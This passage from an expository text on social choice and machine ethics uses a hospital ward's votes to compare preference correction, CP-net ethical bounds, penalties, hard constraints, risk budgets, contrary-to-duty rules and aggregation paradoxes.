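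In *Taking Rights Seriously*, published the same year, Ronald Dworkin instead distinguished personal preferences, about what you get yourself, from external preferences, about what other people get. Suppose a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and some people who never swim support the pool because they admire athletes. The swimmers then benefit from other people's preferences as well as their own, which Dworkin called a form of double counting. He objected to counting kind external preferences as well as hostile ones. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied in 1979 that this counts nobody twice, since each non-swimmer still has one vote and has merely used it for someone else.

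Robert Goodin named this practice in "Laundering Preferences" (1986). He distinguished filters on the preferences that go into a collective decision from filters on its outcomes, such as a right that no majority can override. He also thought that people launder some of their own preferences, because someone who has to defend a choice in public tends to express public-spirited preferences and withhold selfish ones.

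Neither Harsanyi's filter nor Dworkin's would help the patient whom option A sends home early. Harsanyi would leave P1's ballot as it is, because P1 wants an empty bed and bears the patient no ill will. Dworkin's filter could make things worse, because it would count P1's personal preference for an easier shift but exclude a colleague's concern for the patient as an external preference. Dworkin was thinking of citizens who divide resources among themselves, though, whereas the ward's staff decide for others as part of their job.

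### Sen's rankings of rankings

In 1974 Sen proposed a way to judge whole rankings instead of striking out particular preferences. Suppose two wards face a prisoner's dilemma. Each has a spare nurse and decides separately whether to lend her to an emergency team. Each ward would most like to keep its nurse while the other lends. Its second choice is that both lend, its third that both keep, and its last that it lends alone. Each ward does better by keeping its nurse whatever the other does, so both keep theirs and get their third choice.

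If both wards instead acted as if they ranked mutual lending first, and trusted each other to do so, both would lend, and each would get the second choice in its original ranking. Sen suggested that a moral code could be a ranking of such rankings, with the more cooperative one higher. *Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly* (Loreggia, Rossi and Venable, 2017) proposed a way for a computer to do this. The computer would store one reference ranking, written as a "moral CP-net", and order all other rankings by their distance from it.

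Under this approach, one unacceptable ballot can be closer to a moral order than another. On the ward, P1 ranks the early discharge first and P2 ranks it second. Neither ballot is acceptable as it stands, but P2's is closer to a moral order that puts the early discharge last.

### Who decides which preferences are tainted?

Somebody has to draw up the list of antisocial preferences or write the moral CP-net. Since a ballot doesn't record the voter's motive, a manager with the power to correct ballots could call any inconvenient one antisocial. If preferences are also the only basis for judging outcomes, as Harsanyi holds, it is unclear what standard could disqualify some of them. His appeal to goodwill supplies a standard, but it adds a moral premise that no count of preferences could establish.

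Defenders of correcting preferences can answer that counting every preference is also a decision about what counts. In Rawls's example, counting everything gives weight to people's enjoyment of discrimination. That is true, but the critics fear giving someone discretion over individual ballots, and a rule that counts everything gives nobody that discretion.

A test published in advance would limit the discretion of whoever corrects the preferences. Dworkin's test depends only on whose life a preference concerns, which is easier to check than whether the preference is decent. Yet Dworkin doubted that a vote could separate personal preferences from external ones, because many personal preferences depend on external ones. He relied instead on rights that take certain decisions away from the majority. In Goodin's terms, these rights filter the outputs of a vote.

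The least intrusive answer is to let members correct themselves. The ward could return P1's ballot with a note about the missing hours of observation and ask whether P1 wants to change it. This way nobody else judges P1's motives, but the note won't help if P1 already knew about the missing hours.

### Putting the moral order first

Rossi applies the same idea to groups that include machines. Each member orders the same options twice, once by preference and once by ethics, and the group may also have shared ethical principles. A merging step combines them into a single order, which goes to the voting rule. The ethical order has priority, and preferences decide only where they are consistent with it. Rossi presents this as a research question and doesn't give a finished method.

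Suppose the ward's shared moral order puts B (moving a patient) and C (postponing an operation) above A, and doesn't rank B against C. Merging then moves A to the bottom of every ballot and keeps each member's own order of B and C:

| Members | Before merging | After merging |
|---|---|---|
| P1, S1 and S2 | A, C, B | C, B, A |
| P2 and P3 | B, A, C | B, C, A |

C now beats B by three votes to two under plurality and pairwise majority, and by 8 points to 7 under Borda. The ward postpones the operation, as it would under Nozick's approach. All the original ballots put A above C, so the result violates the Pareto principle for those ballots, although it satisfies the principle for the corrected ones. Some voters also lose more than others, since P1, S1 and S2 get their second choice and P2 and P3 get their last.

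The more pairs of options the moral order ranks, the less the members decide. If it also ranked B above C, say because a delayed operation does more harm than a move, every merged ballot would read B, C, A, and the ward could skip the vote.

Gaps in a moral order can also make a single member's merged ranking circular. Suppose the moral order ranks C above A but doesn't rank B against either, and a member prefers A to B and B to C. The merged ranking takes C above A from the moral order, and A above B and B above C from the member's preferences. This can't happen if the moral order sorts the options into levels, such as acceptable and unacceptable, with everything on one level above everything on the next.

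When circles arise, a program could remove them by discarding statements. In *Eliminating Inconsistencies among CP-Theory Qualitative Preferences*, Rauer, Basu and colleagues (2026) studied how to make a group's conditional preferences consistent while discarding as few as possible. They proved the problem NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. A program that only minimises the number of discarded statements could drop "C above A" as readily as a preference about room colours. However, their general formulation lets statements have different weights, so a hospital could weight the moral ones heavily enough that the program would avoid dropping them.

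### Measuring how far preferences stray

Merging is easy with three options, but with thousands the program needs a shortcut. Loreggia, Mattei, Rossi and Venable developed one in 2018 that writes both orders as CP-nets. Rossi and Mattei (2018), in *Building Ethically Bounded AI*, describe the procedure:

1. Measure the distance between the preference CP-net and the ethical one.
2. If the distance is within a first threshold, decide by the preferences alone.
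3. Otherwise, search the preference order for a decision that comes within a second threshold of the ethical principles.

*On the Distance Between CP-nets* (Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues, 2018) bases its distance on Kendall's tau, which counts the pairs that two rankings put in opposite order. Because CP-nets leave some pairs unranked, the measure adds a penalty p for each pair that only one of the two orders ranks. A pair scores 1 if the orders reverse it and 0 if they agree on it or both leave it unranked. The penalty must be at least 0.5 and below 1. If p were below 0.5, going from one order to another through a third could be shorter than going directly. The final distance is the sum of the scores divided by the number of pairs that at least one order ranks, so it lies between 0 and 1.

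The same measure works on the ward's rankings. This table uses p = 0.5 and the moral order that puts B and C above A:

| Ballot | A and B | A and C | B and C | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, B (P1, S1, S2) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| B, A, C (P2, P3) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| C, B, A (P1, S1, S2 after merging) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.17 |

Even the merged ballot isn't at distance zero, because it ranks B against C and the moral order doesn't. With a first threshold of 0.6, the program would accept P2's ballot unchanged, although P2 would rather send a patient home early than postpone an operation. To prevent this, the first threshold has to be below 0.5.

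### Two approximations and a blind spot

Calculating the exact distance takes too long for large CP-nets. Loreggia and colleagues show that no fast method can even decide in every case whether the distance is zero, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. They therefore offer two approximations.

The first measure fills the gaps in each order by comparing options one feature at a time in a fixed sequence, as a dictionary orders words letter by letter. It then calculates the share of pairs of options that the orders rank in opposite ways, working directly from the CP-nets' statements without listing the options. The second measure adds up the statements on which the CP-nets differ, weighting each by roughly how many pairs of options it affects. It does not require the CP-nets to share a common sequence of features.

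Calculating the exact distance between two CP-nets with nine features took about 33 seconds, while each approximation took 27 milliseconds. When used to judge which of two CP-nets was closer to a third, the first approximation was wrong about 9% of the time and the second about 13%. Loreggia and colleagues generated the CP-nets at random because they lacked real data.

Average error rates can hide a serious failure on the one feature that matters. Suppose a ward plan has ten independent yes-or-no features, and a member agrees with the moral order on nine of them but prefers a short observation to a full one. The exact distance, with p = 0.5, is about 0.25. Under the first approximation, the distance depends on where observation comes in the sequence of features. If it comes last, reversing it swaps only neighbouring options, 512 of 523,776 pairs, for a distance of 0.001. If it comes first,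 the distance is 0.5. Because the features are independent, the members' preferences don't determine the sequence. A designer who happened to list observation last would get a program that rates this member almost perfectly ethical and then chooses the short observation. The second approximation gives 0.1 whatever the sequence.

The second threshold has a similar weakness. Suppose the moral order favours full observation, a call to the family and an operation on time, and the threshold permits one departure from the morally best plan. The member's favourite plan has a short observation and no call, so the search rejects it. But the search may then stop at a plan that adds the call and keeps the short observation, which still breaks the safety constraint.

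Loreggia and colleagues write that ethical priorities should override preferences when the two conflict. Thresholds are a weaker rule because they allow some conflict. That may be reasonable for being gentle with patients, which is a matter of degree, but it doesn't suit a 24-hour minimum.

### What the correction costs, and later work

Loreggia (2018), in *Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making*, reports an experiment on how much the procedure worsens a decision, judged by the preferences it overrides. The quality of the decision "does not significantly degrade" when it conforms to the ethical principles. This is encouraging for a single decision maker, who can often find another option that is nearly as attractive when there are many. A group with few options is less likely to find one. On the ward, for example, P2 and P3 go from their second choice to their last.

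Later work has mostly made the distance faster to compute. *CPMETRIC* (Loreggia, Rossi and colleagues, 2018) trained a neural network to predict it using the CP-nets' structure and statements. The network was faster and more accurate than the best earlier approximation, again on randomly generated CP-nets, with three to seven features. In *Metric Learning for Value Alignment*, Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues used the network to decide whether a proposed course of action is closer to a user's preferences or to a set of ethical constraints. Their example is a driver who wants to go as fast as possible, even if that means running over small animals.

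Other researchers have tried to represent more ethical ideas in the notation. *How to model contrary-to-duty with GCP-nets* (Loreggia, Calegari and colleagues, 2022) uses a generalised form of CP-net to represent duties that arise when someone has broken another duty. For example, hospital staff who have wrongly sent a patient home should at least telephone the next day.

It is still unclear where the moral order should come from. In *Modeling and Reasoning with Preferences and Ethical Priorities in AI Systems*, Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues take it from the agent's community, but communities disagree and change their minds. Rossi notes that hand-written rules work only in very narrow domains, while systems that learn from people's behaviour could miss basic principles. Rossi and Mattei describe a film recommender that learns from a parent's examples which films a child may watch. The parent's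 authority is clear in that case, but on a ward with five members and several patients, it isn't obvious whose examples the system should learn from. Rossi and Mattei list "who is going to decide" among the open questions.

They also ask how ethical bounds on single agents carry over to teams. Ideally, a team of ethically bounded members would itself be ethically bounded, but they think it more realistic to expect the members' behaviour to give only some information about the team's. Even if every ballot complies, members who vote separately on the parts of a plan can end up choosing a forbidden plan.

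### When only the software is corrected

A hospital can reprogram S1 and S2, but if it rewrote a nurse's ballot without asking, it would in effect be casting the nurse's vote. In practice, correction may therefore reach only the software. Suppose S1 and S2 now submit C, B, A, while the three people vote as before:

| Member | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | A | C | B |
| S1 | C | B | A |
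| S2 | C | B | A |
| P2 | B | A | C |
| P3 | B | A | C |

After the correction, B beats A by four to one, A beats C by three to two, and C beats B by three to two. The original ballots had a winner under pairwise majority, but the corrected ballots produce a cycle, so no option wins.

The cycle gives whoever sets the agenda control over the outcome, because each option wins under some order of votes. If the ward first votes between B and C, C wins and then loses to A, so the patient goes home early. If the first vote is between A and B, B wins and then loses to C. If it is between A and C, A wins and then loses to B. A chair who wants the bed can therefore still get it by holding the vote between B and C first.

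Under Borda, B wins with 6 points, against 5 for C and 4 for A. Under plurality, B and C tie with two votes each. The partial correction is a real improvement under both rules because it keeps the patient in hospital. Pairwise majority produces a cycle, which the ward needs some way to break. One common method ignores the narrowest victory, but two victories here are equally narrow, and B or C wins depending on which is ignored. Early discharge loses either way because its defeat by B is the widest in the cycle.

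### Can a more moral ballot make the result worse?

Rossi proposes that rules should satisfy monotonicity, meaning that if one member adopts a more moral ranking, the group's choice should become more moral. Taken literally, this is too strict, because changing a single ballot often doesn't change the outcome. A weaker version requires only that such a change never make the group's choice less moral.

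The Borda count fails even the weaker version. Suppose the moral order ranks all three options, with B best, C second and A worst. The ward starts from the ballots above, with only S1 and S2 corrected, and then P2 and P3 in turn move A from second place to last:

| Members who rank A last | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 and S2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | B |
| S1, S2 and P2 | 3 | 6 | 6 | B and C tie |
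| S1, S2, P2 and P3 | 2 | 6 | 7 | C |

P2 and P3 end up with ballots that match the moral order exactly, but the group's choice changes from the best option to the second best. No tie-break prevents this. The tie-break only determines whose change causes the switch, P3's if B wins the tie or P2's if C wins. The switch happens because Borda violates independence, since moving A down a ballot gives C a point.

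It also gives P2 and P3 a reason not to correct their ballots. Both originally ranked C last, but if they move A, the early discharge, to last place, C wins. If they foresee this, they may leave A second to protect B, even if they agree that the discharge is wrong.

Some rules do satisfy the weaker property. The ward could ask each member for a favourite, line up the five answers from least to most moral and choose the middle one. With three options, moving a ballot closer to the moral order never makes its favourite less moral, so the middle answer can't get worse. Under this rule, only one of A's three supporters has to switch to prevent the early discharge. If P1 switches to C, the answers are A, A, C, B, B, and C wins. But the ward must first agree on a moral order for all the options. Also, with the original ballots the answers are A, A, A, B, B, so the patient still goes home six hours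 early.

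## Ethics as an extra vote, a penalty or a fixed limit

The hospital could leave the members' ballots as they are and add a ballot for ethics. Greene and colleagues asked whether ethical principles can be modelled as the preferences of one more, "dummy" member. Someone would fill in this ballot from the hospital's principles and the facts of the case, so it could put the early discharge (A) last on Monday, when the patient has had only 18 of the required 24 hours, but not on Tuesday, when A is harmless. The extra ballot would also end the conflict with the Pareto principle. If it counts as a member's ballot and ranks A below C, the group no longer unanimously prefers A to C.

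### How many votes ethics would need

Suppose the ethics ballot for Monday ranks postponing an operation (C) first, moving a patient (B) second and the early discharge (A) last. The table shows the result as the ward adds copies of this ballot to the original five.

| Ethics ballots | Plurality: A, B, C | Borda: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 2, 0: A wins | 8, 4, 3: A wins |
| 1 | 3, 2, 1: A wins | 8, 5, 5: A wins |
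| 2 | 3, 2, 2: A wins | 8, 6, 7: A wins |
| 3 | 3, 2, 3: A and C tie | 8, 7, 9: C wins |
| 4 | 3, 2, 4: C wins | 8, 8, 11: C wins |

Adding one ethics ballot does not change the result. C needs at least three ethics ballots to win under Borda and four under plurality. Under pairwise majority, two ethics ballots let B beat A by four to three, but A still beats C and C still beats B, so the result is a cycle. C needs at least six to beat both A and B.

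These numbers depend on the ward's profile, and other profiles require a heavier ethics ballot. Suppose all n members prefer a forbidden option to the only permitted one. An ethics ballot with weight w then prevails only if w is greater than n. Plurality can require the same weight with any number of options, because every member might put the forbidden one first. Borda can require it too. If all n members rank the options A, B, C and the ethics ballot ranks them C, B, A, then A gets 2n points, B gets n + w and C gets 2w, so neither B nor C overtakes A until w exceeds n.

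An ethics ballot that outweighs all the members together also decides every other vote between two options. Suppose the ward votes on whether to hold its weekly meeting in the morning or the afternoon, and the ethics ballot slightly favours the afternoon because it suits one visitor. The afternoon wins even if all five members want the morning. In Arrow's terms, the ethics ballot is a dictator. If its weight is lowered to n or less, it is no longer guaranteed to block a wrong that all n members vote for. The weight needed also grows with the group. A weight of 5.5 is enough for five members but not for six, so it becomes too low if someone adds another copy of S1.

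The ethics ballot could be left blank on harmless questions. On Monday it could rank B and C equally, both above A, and leave the choice between them to the members. That solves the problem of the weekly meeting, but the ballot then does little more than exclude A. Ethical principles can therefore be modelled as one more member only if that member outweighs all the others and abstains unless a principle is at stake, and it is simpler to call this a limit.

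Greene and colleagues also sketched a group in which some agents apply simple rules, others make limited cost-benefit calculations, and the group acts on a weighted combination of their answers. They took the idea from brain research. People who consider pushing someone off a footbridge to save five others tend to feel drawn to both "don't kill" and "save the most lives", and a further process seems to determine which judgement they trust. A system built this way could learn when to rely on its own calculations, so the weights would vary from case to case. No agent would be a permanent dictator, but the hardest ethical judgement would then be how to set the weights.

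### A price for each violation

A soft constraint is a condition that can be met to a degree and can be outweighed. The usual way to apply one is to subtract a penalty from the members' total. The group chooses the option x with the highest value of

u₁(x) + u₂(x) + … + uₙ(x) − λ · v(x),

where uᵢ(x) is member i's rating, v(x) is the size of the violation and λ is the price per unit.

With the ratings used earlier for the additive rule, the five members give A a total of 39, B 27 and C 23. A falls six hours short of the required observation, so it loses to B if the penalty is more than 2 points per missing hour. At 3 points, A drops to 21 and B wins. On Tuesday there is no violation, so the penalty is zero and A wins with 39. Unlike a heavily weighted ethics ballot, the penalty leaves harmless questions to the members.

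A price of 3 works for these ratings but not for all. If members rate options from 0 to 10, n members might all give the forbidden option 10 and every permitted option 0. Its lead is then 10n points, and the penalty defeats it only if

λ > 10n / v.

For a one-hour violation, the penalty must exceed 50 points an hour with five members and 500 with fifty. Shorter violations need a higher hourly penalty, unless the hospital deducts a flat amount for any violation. Averaging the ratings instead of summing them has the same effect as multiplying the penalty by n, even though n no longer appears in the formula. If the penalty stays fixed, copies of a software member can outweigh it. At 3 points an hour, one more copy of S1 (which rates A at 9 and B at 3) makes A and B tie at 30, and a second copy makes the early discharge win again.

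Machine-learning researchers have run into the same problem. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that fixed penalties are often the wrong default when a requirement is non-negotiable. One reason is that sometimes no price gives the right answer. Suppose the ward may delay an operation by at most three hours and has these plans:

| Plan | Delay | Members' total |
|---|---|---|
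| X | 10 hours | 40 |
| Y | 3 hours | 24 |
| Z | None | 20 |

Y is the best plan within the limit. If the ward instead subtracts points for every hour of delay, X wins when the penalty is below 2 points an hour and Z wins when it is above 2. At exactly 2, X and Z tie at 20 while Y has 18. The ward therefore gets either an unacceptable delay or more caution than it asked for. Ramirez and colleagues prove the same for a problem with continuous choices, minimising cos x while keeping sin x below a limit, where every penalty pushes the answer to one end of the range or the other.

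Penalising only the hours beyond the limit solves this case, since Y then wins at any penalty weight above about 2.3. Ramirez and colleagues exempt such penalties from their criticism, but the form of the penalty still matters. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, points out that smooth penalties, such as the square of the excess, typically match a constraint exactly only as the penalty weight goes to infinity. This is because the first few minutes over the limit add almost no penalty. If each extra hour is worth g points to the members and the penalty for an excess of e hours is λe² points, the best choice is e = g / (2λ), which is above zero for any finite λ. With g = 2 and λ = 10, the ward overruns by six minutes. A penalty proportional to the excess prevents the overrun once λ is greater than g, but g is a total over the members, so it tends to rise with their number.

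Ramirez and colleagues' other objection is about accountability. If a hospital raises the permitted delay from three hours to four, anyone can see that it has relaxed its rule. Lowering λ can relax the rule just as much but look like technical tuning. In their example, developers require a language model to produce no unsafe responses, but a fixed penalty lets it produce a few in return for slightly more helpful answers. They recommend methods that keep the limit as an explicit constraint and adjust the penalty's weight during training until the model meets it. They don't object to penalties for things that really are matters of degree, which probably include gentleness with patients.

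The film recommender that Rossi and Mattei describe has a balance of this kind, with a parameter that moves it smoothly from following only the parent's examples to following only the child's ratings. An intermediate setting suits a parent who would like somewhat fewer violent films, but a parent who has banned a film presumably wants the recommender to follow only the parent's examples.

No number of members could outweigh an infinite penalty, but Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, explains why such a penalty goes wrong under uncertainty. Suppose a doctor has three drugs that all cure a fatal disease, but whose risks of a fatal reaction are 20%, 1% and one in a hundred million. If a death counts as infinitely bad, so does any chance of one, because infinity times a positive probability is still infinity. All three drugs then have an expected value of minus infinity, so the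 doctor may choose any of them.

Smith develops a repair that keeps lives and lesser goods on separate scales, so that risks of death can still be compared with each other. It also ignores negligible risks, because otherwise it would be wrong to drive to a pharmacy for headache tablets when the trip might kill someone. Chad Lee-Stronach first introduced both ideas in *Moral priorities under risk* (2020). Smith suggests that whether a risk is negligible should depend on how abnormal the bad outcome would be rather than how probable it is.

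### Excluding options before or after the count

A hard constraint is a condition that excludes any option that fails it. It needs no penalty or weight, and new members or copies can't outvote it. Greene and colleagues note that it can be seen as a soft constraint with only two levels of satisfaction. In a group decision, however, no amount of support for an option can compensate for failing the constraint.

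The ward still has to decide when to exclude A. If it removes A before counting, as under Nozick's approach, C beats B by three to two. If it counts first, the Borda scores are A 8, B 4 and C 3, so B wins once A is removed. With the same ballots and the same limit, the ward would postpone an operation under one procedure and move a patient under the other.

The results differ because A affects the points gap between B and C. P2 and P3 rank A between them, so each of those ballots gives B a two-point lead over C. P1, S1 and S2 rank C directly above B, so each gives C a one-point lead. B is therefore ahead by four points to three. Once A is removed, every ballot gives a one-point lead, and C wins by three to two. Plurality has the same fault, because B is second on the original list but loses the recount without A. Under pairwise majority, the order of steps makes no difference here because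 the contest between B and C doesn't involve A.

Excluding options before the count seems better because it gives the result the ward would have reached if nobody had proposed the early discharge. If the ward excludes options after the count, anyone who can add to the ballot can influence the choice among the permitted options by proposing one that is certain to be excluded. A supporter of B, for example, would have good reason to put A on Monday's list.

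The drawback is that, with twenty patients, the ward would have to check about 3.5 billion plans before the vote. It could instead check only the winner, remove it if it fails, and recount until a winner passes. On Monday's ballots this gives the same result as excluding A first, because A wins the first count. In other cases, a permitted option may win the Borda count while a forbidden option lower on the list still affects the scores. For example, if P1, S1 and S2 all submitted C, B, A, B would win at once by 7 points to 6, but C would win by three to two if the ward removed A first.

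The heavy ethics ballot that ranks B and C equally works like the second procedure. If tied options share their points, each copy of the ballot gives 1.5 points to B and 1.5 to C. With three copies, the totals are 8 for A, 8.5 for B and 7.5 for C, so B wins. Even when an ethics ballot only excludes A, A can still determine which permitted option wins.

### Limits on risk

The ward can compare 18 hours with 24, but it can't know in advance whether a patient will deteriorate on the way to another ward. For such cases Greene and colleagues proposed chance constraints, which permit an option if

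P(violation) ≤ d,

where d is the highest probability the group will accept. Suppose A is already out, and the chance of serious harm to a patient is 0.5% for B and 2% for C. With d at 1%, only B passes. With d at 3%, both pass and C wins by three to two. The choice of d can therefore decide the outcome, and members who disagree about the probabilities must first settle on one.

A limit on each decision does not limit the total. If 100 independent decisions each carry a 1% risk, the probability of at least one violation is

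1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

To keep the total to 1%, the ward could allow 0.01% per decision. This follows from Boole's inequality: the probability of at least one violation is never more than the sum of the separate probabilities, even if the decisions aren't independent. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) uses the inequality for the same purpose. The shares don't have to be equal. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) divides the risk among constraints to minimize the plan's objective function, while keeping the sum of the shares within the total.

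A group that keeps revising its plans can exceed its risk limit without noticing. Suppose the ward plans two nights ahead and accepts a total risk of 10%. On the first night it chooses a plan that uses the whole 10% that night and leaves no risk for the second. On the second night it plans afresh, treats the full 10% as available again and uses it. Each plan was within the limit, but the total risk is 1 − 0.9² = 19%. In *Planning on a (Risk) Budget*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2021) proved that planning software for vehicles can reuse its full risk allowance in this way at every step. In their remedy, the software subtracts the risk of each action from the allowance and accepts a new plan only if an emergency stop would also fit within what is left. In two simulated driving experiments, this method was safer and less cautious than the strong alternatives they compared it with.

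A running budget is awkward on a ward because whether a patient may go home on the 30th could depend on the risks that other patients took earlier in the month. Without a budget, the group faces a puzzle that Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, set out for any absolute prohibition. A prohibition that applies whenever there is some chance of a violation forbids nearly everything, since almost any action might break a promise you have forgotten, while one that applies only when a violation is certain almost never applies. A threshold in between can permit each of two actions but forbid doing both. With a limit of 1%, the ward may discharge either of two patients who each face a 0.9% risk, but not both, because the combined risk is about 1.8%.

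Huemer's main example is criminal punishment. A court that demands certainty can't convict anyone, and a court system that accepts anything less will almost certainly punish some innocent people.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply that moral constraints protect individual people, so small risks to different people shouldn't be added up into one large wrong. On this view the ward may discharge both patients, because neither faces more than a 1% risk. This suggests giving each patient a separate risk budget. A patient exposed to a hundred independent 1% risks has a 63% chance of harm, so the ward should count those risks together. If the same risks are spread across a hundred patients, each has only a 1% chance of harm, but the hospital will still probably harm at least one of them, which gives its managers a practical reason to watch the total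 too.

### When every option breaks a limit

Huang and colleagues' software can fall back on stopping the vehicle, but the ward may have no equivalent. Suppose option A again ends observation six hours early, option B puts a patient in a ward without the heart monitor they need, and option C delays an operation past its medical deadline. The limits exclude all three options, but if everyone stays in place, the next emergency patient has no bed.

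The ward could rank its limits and apply them in order, skipping any limit that would remove every remaining option. Suppose the order is deadline, monitor, observation. The deadline limit removes C and the monitor limit removes B. Only A is left, so the ward skips the observation limit and sends the patient home early. If the order is instead observation, deadline, monitor, then A and C are removed and B wins. Because each option breaks a different limit, the ranking alone determines the result and the five ballots have no effect.

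A strict ranking also ignores how serious each breach is. An operation that misses its deadline by five minutes counts the same as one that misses it by a day. A penalty takes the size of each breach into account, which is a reason to use one, but only after the fixed limits have excluded every option. Greene and colleagues proposed something similar, with hard constraints for the basic ethical "laws", prioritised, context-dependent constraints for the rest of ordinary morality, and a program to resolve conflicts. They did not describe how the program would resolve them.

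### After a breach, and where the rules are silent

Limits may also fail to guide people who have already broken one. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (Calegari, Loreggia and colleagues, 2020) discusses an imaginary town of cat lovers that forbids dogs. The town also dislikes fences, but anyone who keeps a dog anyway must put up a white fence. Logicians call such fallback rules contrary-to-duty obligations.

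Standard deontic logic, the usual formal logic of obligation, cannot express them. It counts something as obligatory if it is true in every perfect world, where everyone does what they should. Perfect worlds in this town contain no dogs and no fences, so under this logic there can be no duty to build a fence. A filter that sorts outcomes only into permitted and forbidden cannot express these duties either, because it rejects a fenced dog and a loose dog alike.

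Calegari and colleagues use a CP-net instead, which can rank one breach as worse than another. Three statements are enough for dogs and fences:

- no dog rather than a dog;
- without a dog, no fence rather than a fence;
- with a dog, a fence rather than no fence.

Together they rank no dog and no fence first, a fence without a dog second, a fenced dog third and an unfenced dog last. The ward could rank its outcomes the same way, with full observation first, early discharge followed by a telephone call second, and early discharge without a call last. If the members vote for A anyway, or a nurse makes a mistake, the staff still know what to do next.

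The town's rules expressly allow cats but don't mention bobcats. John thinks he may keep a bobcat because nothing forbids it, while the mayor thinks he should have asked. A CP-net can record the difference between the two animals by treating having a cat and not having one as equally good, and outcomes with and without a bobcat as incomparable, because the town has expressed no preference about bobcats. A simple filter treats John's bobcat like a cat and allows it.

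Suppose someone on the ward proposes to send the patient home with a wearable monitor, but the observation rule was written before such devices existed. If the ward excludes only what the rules forbid, the proposal may pass without anyone considering whether it is safe. If the ward admits only what the rules expressly allow, it will reject the proposal even if it is excellent. A program could mark the proposal as unregulated and refer it to a person before the vote.

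### When following the rule does harm

Suppose a patient has had 23 of the 24 hours and feels well, and an ambulance is bringing someone who will die without a bed. Moving anyone else would take too long, but the limit still forbids the discharge. Greene and colleagues note that a rule applied strictly can fail in two ways, by giving a bad result, as here, or by giving no result. In reply they cite Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, which held that a good judge needs the virtue of equity as well as a habit of following the law. Equity is the use of independent judgement to correct or supplement a rule in such cases.

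On the ward, somebody would need the authority to make exceptions. If a majority of the five members held it, the limit would be worthless on Monday, because the three who want the bed could vote to suspend it. Someone outside that majority would have to hold the authority, and should probably have to record the reason for each exception. Recognising a case that deserves an exception is harder, and Greene and colleagues left open how to build that ability into a machine.

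One approach is to study how people decide when a rule can be broken. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) asked people about jumping a queue. They recruited 407 participants online and kept the 301 who passed an attention check. They randomly assigned each participant to a queue at a deli, a bathroom or airport security, with 25 scenarios across the three settings. In the deli scenarios, one customer has dropped a spoon, another is diabetic and urgently needs sugar, and a third wants a sandwich.

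Participants said yes or no to each case. They also rated how much better or worse off the queue-jumper, various people in the queue and the queue as a whole would be, and answered a question about what would happen if everyone in the same situation jumped the queue. Half answered these questions before judging the cases and half afterwards. The order made no detectable difference to the judgements in any of the 25 scenarios.

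The share of people who approved of jumping the queue varied by degrees from case to case, so the judgements didn't follow a simple rule. If people had applied "never jump the queue", nearly everyone would have objected every time. If they had exempted anyone who didn't want the queue's main service, such as someone who only needed a new spoon, nearly everyone would have approved in some cases and objected in the rest. Of all the ratings, the one about everyone doing the same correlated most strongly with approval. The effect on other people also mattered, but the benefit to the queue-jumper didn't seem to. Judgements about the airport differed from those about the other two places, possibly because people regard its rules as stricter.

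Awad and colleagues then extended the CP-net to represent this. They used one layer for the facts of a scenario, a second for estimates such as the harm to others, and a third for the judgement. Because the judgement can depend on the estimates or directly on a fact, a machine could apply a rule immediately in some cases and work out the consequences in others.

Asking what would happen if everyone did the same separates the ward's two cases fairly well. If every ward discharged patients six hours early whenever it wanted a bed, the observation period would soon be meaningless. If every ward released a patient one hour early to save a life, most people would probably accept it. P1's wish for an empty bed would not count if people judge discharges as they judged queues. But they may not, since a queue-jumper delays others by a few minutes and an early discharge can lead to a death. Awad and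 colleagues also describe their work as a study of what people think is right, which may differ from what is right. Even if the hospital uses the graded answers only as a guide to opinion, it must still decide how many people have to approve of an exception before a machine may make it.

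## Separate votes that combine into a forbidden decision

A single option is easy to check against a limit, but a ward often votes on its plan one part at a time. The combined plan can then break the limit even when every member's ballot respects it.

Suppose P1, P2 and S1 vote on three measures for the night. The hospital permits any two of the measures but not all three, because together they would leave too few staff checking too many patients too seldom.

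| Member | Lend a nurse to another ward | Take an extra patient | Check patients less often |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| P2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| S1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each ballot contains votes for two measures, which is within the limit. But each measure wins by two votes to one, so the ward adopts all three. In *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, Grandi uses the same pattern of ballots to illustrate the multiple election paradox, in which separate votes add up to a combination that nobody voted for. Correcting the ballots beforehand would not help, because each one is already within the limit.

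The result can even be worse for every member than adopting no measures. This happens if each member dislikes the measure they opposed more than they value the other two together. Large majorities don't prevent forbidden decisions either. If the hospital permitted any nine of ten measures but not all ten, each measure could have 90% support even though no member voted for all ten.

### The discursive dilemma

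Legal scholars found a similar problem in courts. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes three judges who must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Broken? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
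| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's views are consistent, but the court accepts both grounds for liability and still finds the defendant not liable. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. A group that follows its members' majority on every question risks contradicting itself, and avoiding this sometimes means overruling a majority.

In another of their examples, three employees who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Their votes on the three questions have the same pattern as the ward's. A majority says yes to each question, yet all three employees oppose giving up the pay rise.

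List and Pettit proved that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem concerns a group of at least two people who judge at least two basic statements, P and Q, together with "P and Q" and its negation. It sets three conditions for the rule:

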